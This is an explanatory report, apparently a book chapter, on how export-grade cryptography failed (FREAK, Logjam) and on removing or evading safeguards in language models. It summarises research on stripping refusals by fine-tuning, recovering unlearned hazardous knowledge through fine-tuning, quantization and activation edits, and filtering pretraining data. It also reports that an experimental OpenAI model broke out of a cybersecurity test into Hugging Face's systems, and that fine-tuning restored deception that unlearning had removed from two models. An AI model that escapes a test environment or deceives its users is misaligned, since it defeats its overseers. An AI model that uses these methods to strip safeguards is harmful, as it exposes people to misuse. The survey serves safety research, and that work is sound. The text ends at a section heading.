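On 3 March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues in France had discovered. An attacker who controls part of the network between a browser and a server can pose as the browser and request export mode. The server then sends a weak 512-bit key. Browsers should have rejected it, but the CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) explains that some software accepted such keys even though it had not requested them. By then, according to the publisher Feisty Duck, anyone could break a 512-bit key within hours for as little as $100. The faulty software included OpenSSL,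 the successor to SSLeay, the library that Australians had written beyond the reach of the export rules.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet for servers that still accepted the weak mode. On the day of the announcement, 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust accepted it, as did 9.6% of secure web servers at the million most popular domains. Within about a week, these shares had fallen to 6.5% and 8.5%. The websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission still accepted the weak mode at that point. The NSA's site had also been affected. The percentages measure how many servers would have accepted a weak connection, not how many were attacked, and an attack also required a vulnerable browser.

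Logjam, which researchers disclosed that May, exploited a flaw in the TLS standard rather than a browser bug. A server signed its part of the key exchange, but the signature did not cover whether the exchange was export or normal. An attacker could therefore present a weak export exchange as a normal one, and a browser that followed the standard would accept it. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) found that 8.4% of secure sites among the top million were vulnerable, as were 3.4% of all servers with trusted certificates and 14.8% of the mail servers they scanned.

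The attack took little computation to repeat because servers used the same large prime numbers. Most of the work of breaking this kind of key exchange depends only on the prime, and 92% of the vulnerable popular sites used one of two primes. The researchers spent about a week of computing on each prime, after which they could break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds.

Adrian and colleagues blame the policy of deliberately weakening encryption. Bhargavan told other researchers that "obsolete crypto can bite you decades later". That is true of export encryption because companies added a second, weaker mode alongside the strong one, and every server that offered the weaker mode had to be changed once it had no purpose. A program that lacks a function has no such mode for an attacker to switch on. After Logjam, the main browser makers began rejecting short keys, fifteen years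 after the government had stopped requiring them.

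## Language models trained to refuse

Netscape's Communicator 4 contained full-strength encryption that most foreign users could not switch on until a free patch enabled it. A language model trained to refuse is similar. Its weights contain the knowledge needed to answer a dangerous request, but training makes the model decline to use it. Refusal is therefore the weakest form of omission, if it counts as omission at all, and it gives a baseline for judging stronger forms. A developer who claims to have removed knowledge from a model should be able to show that restoring it takes clearly more effort than removing a refusal.

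### What refusal training changes

After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for something dangerous. Developers usually fine-tune it in two stages. First, the model learns to imitate written examples, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Then people or another model rate its answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Neither stage is designed to remove what the model learned in pretraining.

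Much of what refusal training changes is in the first few words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to a small chat model from Meta's Llama 2 family, and 96% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model from before refusal training gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions, but when the researchers started each answer with a refusal phrase, that share fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Pretraining had already taught the model how a refusal continues, so refusal training could get most of its effect by making the opening likely. Training a model to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer made it more resistant to several common attacks.

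In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much capability refusals hide. They multiplied the share of multiple-choice questions related to hazardous biology that a model got right by the share of openly dangerous requests that it complied with. On the multiple-choice questions, they took whichever option the model rated most probable, so they got an answer even where the model would normally refuse. If a model gets 70% of the questions right and complies with 5% of the requests, its score is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If someone then removes the refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the score becomes 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, although the model has learned nothing new.

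Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference the safety gap. It widened with model size across Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion weights, probably because larger models know more biology, so their refusals hide more. The trend is more informative than any single value because the questions have four options, and a model that knew no biology but complied with every request would still score about 0.25. Picking the right option is also much easier than carrying out a laboratory procedure.

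Refusals can make a test of a model's knowledge useless. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, scored zero on a set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it further, it beat the human experts' score on the same questions. Some of that rise came from extra training in biology and web browsing, so it overstates what the refusals alone had hidden. But OpenAI also made a version with only the refusals removed, which refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its score on a general science test.

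OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that anyone assessing an open-weight release should test versions that a malicious user could feasibly make. Such testing was not common. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed.

### Ten examples, and $200

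In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, on ten examples through OpenAI's public service for less than $0.20. Before and after, they gave the model 330 instructions that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. With a hundred examples, it rose to 91.8%. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with fifty.

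The test covered eleven kinds of misuse and included none of the training examples, so the content of the new answers must have come almost entirely from pretraining.

In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, also removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, which had been the most capable open-weight model at its release. The training data and the rent for a single graphics processor cost at most $200. On a test of 783 harmful requests that the researchers wrote with GPT-4's help, Meta's version refused 744 (95%) and theirs refused 5 (0.6%). Because counting refusals doesn't measure the quality of the answers, they also ran two general tests. The modified model did no worse than the original, scoring 0.63 against 0.62 on one test and 0.83 against 0.82 on the other.

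Lermen and colleagues kept their modified model and training data private, which limited the harm from their own experiment. But Casper and colleagues note that others have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable safeguards, so most people who want a model without refusals no longer have to pay even $200. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) first showed that people can also remove refusal by editing a model's weights, without any retraining.

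The 2023 prices are for models that are small by current standards. TechNode reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, forty times the 70 billion of the largest Llama 2. Loading them takes far more hardware than the single processor that Lermen and colleagues rented. The small amount of training needed should carry over to larger models better than the prices do.

### Twenty-one models under the same test

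The early experiments covered few models, and each team chose its own test. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) modified 21 open-weight models in nine ways, making 40 attempts for each combination of model and method. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had at most 8 billion weights. The researchers selected the most harmful version from each set of attempts, excluding any that had lost more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. An automated judge scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

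Every model reached at least 0.74 under at least one modification. Those with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a few preliminary runs, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-weight Llama reached 0.93, so there was no sign that size protects a model.

When the researchers dropped the limit on lost ability and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, one Qwen model's general score fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model will answer any request, but most of its answers will be wrong. Removing refusals carelessly can therefore ruin a model, and harmfulness scores published without a test of general ability are hard to interpret. Even with the limit, the judge gave higher scores to convincing answers, which may be false.

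Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama 3 model to which other research teams had added defences against such modification. Most of these defences made little difference. One, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 0.18 on general knowledge before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of modifications while keeping the model useful.

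The results were better against a deliberately weakened attack. After the researchers tuned one defence against that attack, it cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could be useful on a hosted service, where the developer decides how much fine-tuning a customer may do. It is much less useful on a downloaded model, because nobody can stop a person who has the weights from using a stronger attack.

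According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), fine-tuning can often undo refusal training with little computing, while undoing a strict filter on the pretraining data often takes significantly more.

### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two popular collections of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. The share of worst-rated answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% with the other. For the small Llama 2 chat model, the share rose from under 1% to 16.1% and 12.1%. These increases are smaller than those produced by ten harmful examples, but a company that adapts a model for tutoring schoolchildren, for example, may never think to check for them.

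*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects in some models. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, models that had refused nearly everything gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of harmful requests. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. Any explanation has to account for why the same training affected refusal so much more than science accuracy.

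Researchers have offered several explanations for the loss of refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats it as ordinary forgetting, in which a network gets worse at an old task as it learns a new one, and tries existing methods for preserving old skills. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys other explanations. Refusal training may affect only the opening words of a response and a small part of the weights, which would make it easy to overwrite. The much larger amount of pretraining may pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. Or certain harmless examples in the data may happen to push the weights in a direction that undoes refusals.

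Guo and colleagues tested a version of this last idea. They fine-tuned models on the harmless examples that conflicted most with refusal, on those that conflicted least, and on a random selection. Refusals fell sharply in all three cases, and by similar amounts. Conflicting examples may well add to the damage, but they can't be the main cause if it occurs without them.

The researchers think the model still registers a request as harmful but no longer turns this into a refusal. A model processes text through a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer much as it had before, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. The researchers then copied internal activity from one version of the model into the other while both processed the same request, and found that the final layer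 had the most influence over whether the model refused. By their measure, refusals had become 11 times as sensitive to small changes in the final layer's weights, while answers to science questions had become 1.2 times as sensitive. A small change to those weights could therefore turn a refusal into compliance without affecting a chemistry answer.

Refusals are easy to restore, which supports this account. A few examples of refusing were enough to bring them back, and starting the answer with a refusal phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers without changing the weights. A model that could no longer tell which requests were harmful would presumably need more help than that. The disagreement with the forgetting view may be partly about wording, since one could also describe a broken link between recognising harm and refusing as forgetting. Either way, a company that customises a model in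 good faith can test it afterwards and repair the refusals with little effort, though someone who wanted the refusals gone will not do so.

### Why refusal still matters on hosted models

Most of the evidence so far concerns people who can change the weights. Users of a hosted model can't, unless the developer sells fine-tuning, so they have to get past the refusals by wording their requests cleverly. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, notes that the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what. It contrasts this with a pilot test of modified open-weight models, which found almost no guardrails left. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can also check customers' identities and enforce their usage policies. Developers can also change the safeguards when someone finds a way around them.

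A refusal that fails fairly often can still be useful under these conditions. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same chance p of success, independent of the others, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, which gives p ≈ 6.7%.

A service that closed the account after three attempts would limit the chance of success to about 19%. With fifty attempts the chance would be 97%, and nobody counts the attempts that people make on their own machines. Real attackers learn from each failure and open new accounts, so these figures overstate how safe the hosted service is. But they show why the same refusal training protects better when somebody monitors the attempts. The update recommends layering safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring for much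 the same reason, so that one failure isn't decisive.

Fine-tuning services are the weak point in this argument, because they let customers change the weights without having a copy of them. In 2023 OpenAI's checks on uploaded data did not stop any of the training sets that Qi and colleagues used. Better screening would have caught some of them, since GPT-4 gave all 100 openly harmful examples its worst rating. But the researchers also wrote ten examples that passed every check they tried, including GPT-4's, and these raised the share of worst-rated answers from 0% to 87.3%. A developer can also add its own examples of refusals to a customer's data. Adding 100 of them to 100 harmful examples lowered the share of worst-rated answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still more than ten times the original 1.8%. The researchers told OpenAI their results before publishing, so the service may have changed since.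 A developer that finds the remaining risk too high can stop selling fine-tuning.

Refusals on hosted models also hinder defenders. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, and the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Some developers give defensive researchers special access to avoid this problem, but Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find this access much harder to get.

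How much misuse these controls can prevent depends on how many people use models that their developers host. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Many users of these models have a hosting company run them, and that company could monitor requests as OpenAI does. But a customer who objects can switch to another host that offers the same model, or run it at home.

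## Unlearning: removing knowledge after training

Developers use unlearning to try to remove the dangerous knowledge that refusal training leaves in a model. Computer scientists first developed it so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data without retraining a model from scratch. For dangerous knowledge, the ideal result is a model that nobody could tell apart from one never trained on the material, even after further training.

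With unlearning, a developer does not have to pretrain the model again or sort through all the pretraining data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that standard unlearning methods could suppress a skill almost perfectly using labelled examples equal to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Many researchers have since tested whether a skill suppressed this way is gone or only hidden.

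### Forgetting one subject and keeping the rest

Most methods use two collections of text. The forget set covers the dangerous subject, and the retain set covers material that the model should still handle well. The developer fine-tunes the model to make one number, L, as small as possible:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget is large while the model still handles the forget set as it used to. L_retain grows as the model gets worse on the retain set or drifts from its earlier behavior there. The weight α sets how heavily damage to other abilities counts. Gradient difference, one of the simplest methods, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, making the correct next word less likely, and forwards on the retain set.

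The best-known method for dangerous knowledge is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces for each token. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write its two terms essentially as follows:

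L_forget = average of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² over the retain set

Here t is a token, M_updated(t) is its activation at one chosen layer of the model being changed, and M_frozen(t) is its activation at the same layer of an untouched copy. The target is set by u, a vector of length 1 in a random direction, and c, the distance along that direction. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance. The first term pulls activations on dangerous text towards this arbitrary target, and the second keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

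Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so that the target is (6, 8). If a word in the forget set starts at (2, 1), its squared distance from the target is 4² + 7² = 65. The retain term starts at zero because the two copies are still identical. An adjustment then moves the forget word to (5, 7), which cuts its term to 2, but also shifts a word in the retain set by half a unit, which raises the retain term to 0.25. With α = 100, the total is 2 + 100 × 0.25 = 27, down from 65. If the adjustment shifted the retain word by a whole unit instead, the total would rise to 102, so training would avoid it.

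After RMU, the later layers receive something close to noise when a hazardous topic comes up, and the model writes gibberish. Li and colleagues changed weights in only three layers, which made the method practical for a model with 34 billion weights. They searched for a suitable α and settled on 5,000 for one model and 7 for another. In one version of their paper, they call the method CUT and replace the random direction with one meant to represent a novice's ignorance. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats CUT and RMU as two names for the same method.

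### A harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to test whether unlearning had removed hazardous knowledge. It is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop. To make the test safe to publish, the questions cover knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it, and specialists removed anything they considered sensitive. Published counts range from 3,668 to 4,157 questions, depending on the version.

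Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Researchers usually count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, as Dombrowski and colleagues did, so refusals don't affect the result.

CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3%. Guessing alone would score about 25%, so the method removed 36.2 of the 40.5 points that reflected knowledge, or 89%. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Its score on ordinary college biology barely changed, but it lost enough in two related subjects for a student or a network administrator to notice. Its score fell from 52.4% to 22.9% in introductory virology and from 63% to 50% in computer security.

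The proxy appears to track more dangerous knowledge reasonably well. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and their models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. But a multiple-choice test can't measure whether a model could guide someone through a long project. A model can also answer correctly by recalling a memorised sentence, which is quite likely here because many of the biology questions came from freely available papers. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A score near 25% is better evidence that it is harmless, but only if the knowledge is gone, because a model that still had the knowledge but couldn't express it would get the same score.

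### Tests of whether the knowledge is gone

In the first checks, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that CUT did more than mask the knowledge. They also ran an automated search for text that would make a 34-billion-weight model answer a dangerous question. The search succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps and failed against the unlearned one after 2,500. However, when they fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its score recovered, and they acknowledged that CUT would not stop people from restoring the knowledge to an open-weight model.

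That recovery is ambiguous, because the new text covered the forgotten subject. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned on text that left out the hazardous material. They used a version of Zephyr unlearned with RMU, which scored 29.9% on the biology questions, compared with 64.4% for the original. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised its score to 61.6%, which restored 92% of the lost points, while its MMLU score fell by less than two points, so most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

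Łucki and colleagues also trained a version of Zephyr to refuse questions on the same subjects. Its score rose from 27.9% to 57.0% after ten examples, so RMU gave no more protection than refusal training. A third version, trained with a general unlearning method called NPO, recovered somewhat less, to 52.7%, but it had already lost about six points on MMLU before the attack. A thousand examples fully restored the knowledge in all three.

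The similarity makes sense because RMU, like refusal training, depends on a link between recognising a topic and responding to it in a certain way. Breaking that link brings the answers back. Łucki and colleagues restored the RMU model's score to 64.7% by removing certain components of its activations as it ran, without changing any weights. They also found text that raised the score to 53.9% when placed before a question. The scores overstate how useful the recovered model was, though. With some of these texts, the model could converse again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

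Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, reached the same conclusion with a different design. They collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events. After a model had unlearned all of them, they retrained it on four-fifths and tested it on the rest. If the knowledge was gone, learning when one event happened shouldn't help with another. They measured success with a ratio:

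recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. These figures are for versions that kept at least 95% of their accuracy on other material. In one test, the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the forgotten facts.

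The results were different for recently learned facts. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented people's birthdays and then tried to remove them with three methods. For two of the methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. That is close to complete removal, because a model that had never seen the birthdays got 31.2% right after the same retraining. For the third, RMU, the recovery rate was still high. These results suggest that unlearning methods look more durable than they are in the many studies that test them on facts the researchers have just taught the model.

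The test works only for separate facts. It can't measure the loss of a skill such as programming, because practising one part of a skill helps with the rest. It can also miss knowledge hidden in many different places in a model, so a low recovery rate would not prove that the knowledge was gone.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive comparison. It applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, then used eleven attacks to try to recover the model's biology knowledge. Five of the attacks used only prompts, and six changed the model's activations or weights. Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps recovered more than 30 percentage points from every method that had left the model useful, and a single step recovered more than 25 points from six of the eight. Some of these runs used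 text on the forgotten subject, so they don't separate uncovering knowledge from teaching it as cleanly as the other two studies do. But one step is far too little to teach a model virology, and the *Deep Ignorance* models, which were never trained on the hazardous texts, resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

### Knowledge that returns when someone compresses the model

People often compress open-weight models to run them on cheaper machines. The usual method, quantization, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that this rounding alone can undo unlearning. In one case, a model that had unlearned a collection of books retained 13% of its original knowledge of them before quantization and about 89% after.

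The reason is that unlearning changes each weight only slightly, so as not to damage the rest of the model. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If the weights run from w_min to w_max and the compressed format uses N bits, the permitted values lie a distance Δ apart, where

Δ = (w_max − w_min) ÷ 2ᴺ

If unlearning moves a weight by less than half of Δ, the gap between adjacent rounded values, the old and new weights will often round to the same number. Suppose the weights run from −1 to 1 and unlearning moves one of them from 0.510 to 0.520. In a 4-bit format, Δ is 0.125 and both values become 0.5. In an 8-bit format, Δ is about 0.008 and the two values stay different. When most of the weights round to the same numbers as they did before unlearning, the compressed unlearned model is nearly identical to a compressed copy of the original.

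Someone who compresses a model to run it on a laptop could thus restore the missing knowledge by accident, without any training or dangerous text. Developers can probably fix this weakness. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method whose effects lasted through 8-bit and 4-bit compression, although the 4-bit version lost some general ability. Compression is a much easier test than fine-tuning, because rounding a model's weights isn't aimed at recovering what was removed.

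### Attempts to make removal last

By 2024 researchers were designing methods to withstand fine-tuning. In tamper-resistant training, or TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that the dangerous skill stays weak afterwards. Circuit breaking changes the model so that hazardous text produces activations at right angles to the original ones, which later layers can make little use of. Che and colleagues tested both methods, and they call circuit breaking by its technical name, representation rerouting. The table gives some of their results. The first three columns of figures are percentages on the biology questions, and the last is a score for conversation.

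| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on activations or weights | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking did the least damage for the amount of knowledge it suppressed. Prompts recovered almost none of that knowledge, but changing the model's activations or weights recovered 40 of the 44 missing points.

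TAR was the only one of the eight methods that resisted attempts to restore the removed knowledge, but the model often struggled to write fluent sentences. Gradient difference damaged the model's conversation just as badly without giving the same protection, so poor fluency alone can't explain TAR's resistance. Still, few people would want to use the resulting model. Hossain and colleagues found a similar loss of general knowledge in a TAR model built to protect refusals. Deeb and Roger add that TAR is vulnerable, by its inventors' own account, to a common kind of fine-tuning that takes little computing. TAR also requires a lot of computing. When Tang and Khanna (2026) adapted it in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, each training step took ten times as much computing.

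Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Change Is Damage* that a model trained this way can resist relearning a dangerous subject because it has become bad at learning anything. TAR checks that the model keeps its general abilities, but it does so before any simulated fine-tuning, so a model that hardly responded to new training would pass. This matters because companies download open-weight models largely to adapt them, and a model that can't learn a hospital's procedures is of little use to the hospital.

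Their alternative also simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, but applies the same change to an undefended copy of the model. It penalises only the differences between the two copies on harmless text, so it doesn't penalise ordinary learning, which affects both. On average, the defence lowered the recovery of forgotten material by about 30 percentage points and raised accuracy on newly taught tasks by 3.5 points. However, one of the two benchmarks consists of facts about fictional authors that the researchers had first taught the models by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment suggests that such facts are easier to remove permanently than knowledge from pretraining.

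### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models. Lee and colleagues found that it can also produce a student without the knowledge hidden in the teacher.

They began with an experiment that shows why changing a model's behaviour isn't enough to remove knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were practically identical. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had completely unlearned Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same English-only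 teacher, learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. All three had behaved alike before fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights.

A developer with a finished model has no such ideal teacher, so the researchers used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher instead. Students that started from random weights still relearned the missing skill much more slowly than the unlearned models they imitated. In some cases they were nearly as slow as models trained on filtered data.

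Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − m) × unlearned weights + m × b × random noise

The number m, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to destroy, and b sets the strength of the noise. With m = 0 the student is the unlearned model, and with m = 1 and b = 1 it starts from scratch. A larger m made the removal more durable but required more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the result was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% as much computing. For a company that has just finished a very large model, that is close to repeating pretraining. A company that already plans to distil the model would only need to add the unlearning step.

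Those figures come from models with about 100 million weights that were trained to forget Korean or multiplication, under attacks of at most 500 steps. The researchers also tried the method on the WMDP questions with a 2-billion-weight model from Google. It slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88 points on average, and some competing methods offered a similar balance of durability and damage. Lee and colleagues think the model needed more repair, since they could train it on only 0.015% as much text as was used in its original training. A large developer could test that explanation, but these results come from the method's inventors, and the method has not yet been shown to work as well on a large model as on the small ones.

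### Newer methods and the same weakness

Work from 2026 suggests that unlearning is less reliable, even at lowering the score, than the early results implied. Atil and colleagues tried RMU on four newer models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They multiplied the share of hazardous knowledge removed by the share of general ability kept, after correcting both for guessing. On this measure, RMU improved a Mistral model from 0.28 to 0.40, but left Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 unchanged and raised Olmo 3 only from 0.27 to 0.28. Their own variant, which adjusts α automatically during training, did better on three models but scored zero on Llama 3.1.

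None of this involved an attacker. Che and colleagues had cut the biology score of a closely related Llama model from 70% to 26% with RMU, so poor tuning may explain part of the failure. Atil and colleagues found that the best α varied widely between models, so a developer can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on the next without a new search.

RMU's direction doesn't have to be random, either. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pushed activations on hazardous text towards a direction associated with truthfulness. Zephyr's combined biology and cybersecurity score fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, and its score on one multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. They similarly controlled a model's sentiment and its tendency to refuse. This method could replace gibberish with more useful output, but they warn that someone could also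 use it to add unwanted behaviour to a model in the name of safety.

Tang and Khanna applied unlearning to a behaviour instead of a body of knowledge. Their two models, each with 32 billion weights, could often give the correct answer but gave a false one when their instructions rewarded pleasing the user. Training reduced this kind of deception from more than 50% of test cases to under 3%, and the models still followed legitimate instructions. But they report that ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive examples could restore most of the deception. With a defence modelled on TAR, the removal withstood the ten-step attack it had been trained against, but the model became worse at using its instructions. The result matches the earlier ones on biology, although the target was a behaviour and the models were four times the size of the Llama model that Che and colleagues used.

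### What unlearning offers on hosted models

Li, Pan and colleagues designed their method for hosted models. For those models, the relevant column of the table is prompt attacks, where the results are much more encouraging. The best prompt attack raised the circuit-breaking model's score by two points and RMU's by eight, while the original model scored 70% with no attack. Unlearning leaves a hosted model with less to reveal if someone gets past its refusals.

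Those attacks probably understate what a determined user could do. Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% on an RMU model with text alone, although they needed access to the model's internals to find that text. Deeb and Roger note that people have also broken RMU by hand, even though it resisted many automated attacks. A developer can get a more cautious estimate by fine-tuning its own model before release. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. When the UK's AI Security Institute tried prompt attacks it had kept secret from most of the team, fine-tuning still matched or beat them on 60 of the 65.

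Fine-tuning services are as much of a problem for unlearning as for refusals, because fine-tuning on a few harmless examples, which screening would not catch, can undo RMU. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest applying unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, just before the model goes into service. The developer would then have to check each customised model for lost abilities as well as recovered knowledge.

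A developer that hosts its model can also limit the harm to legitimate users by giving the public the unlearned version and letting approved virologists or security staff use the original. Li, Pan and colleagues thought this was especially important in cybersecurity, where defenders need most of the same knowledge as attackers. They thought biology was better suited to unlearning because some of its dangerous parts, such as the history of weapons programmes, have little defensive use.

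For a service with a narrow purpose, the developer can list what to keep instead of what to forget. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, trained small models to keep medical knowledge and produce near-random output on everything else. The system detects such output and replaces it with a fixed refusal. On a 1-billion-weight Llama model, this cut the success rate of prompts designed to get around safeguards from about 50% to at most 0.3%, while the average score on four medical tests fell only from 36.7% to 36.1%. In the same experiments, unlearning from a list of harmful examples stopped every direct request but let through 21% to 23% of the disguised ones. Forgetting everything else suits a hospital's question-answering service, which doesn't need to write code, but it would ruin a general assistant.

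## Language models trained without hazardous biology texts

Unlearning has to remove knowledge that pretraining has already spread through the weights. Filtering the pretraining data avoids that problem, but the developer must choose which of hundreds of millions of documents to leave out before an expensive training run, and can't easily correct a mistake afterwards. The most thorough public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, a study by researchers at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

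### A keyword list, then a classifier

The researchers wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, and used the topics of the WMDP test as harmless stand-ins for it. They first had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on these topics. A program then searched every training document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the main collection, went straight into the training data. The search takes little compute because it doesn't use an AI model.

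A keyword list can't separate laboratory methods from leaflets that advise people to cover their coughs, because both mention pathogens. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate how likely a flagged document was to contain the unwanted material. The classifier processed only flagged documents, so it used about 0.83% as much computing as training the language model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

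Pretraining began with 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a second phase of 50 billion tokens with a larger share of high-quality and specialised text. In the first phase, the "strong" and "weak" filters both removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the total, without using the classifier. They differed only in the second phase, the last eleventh of training. The strong filter again removed every flagged document (9.36%), while the weak filter kept those the classifier classified as harmless and removed 4.96%.

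The researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that, as a result, only 44% of the documents the filter flagged were hazardous, though it caught 98% of the hazardous ones.

### What the filtered models lost

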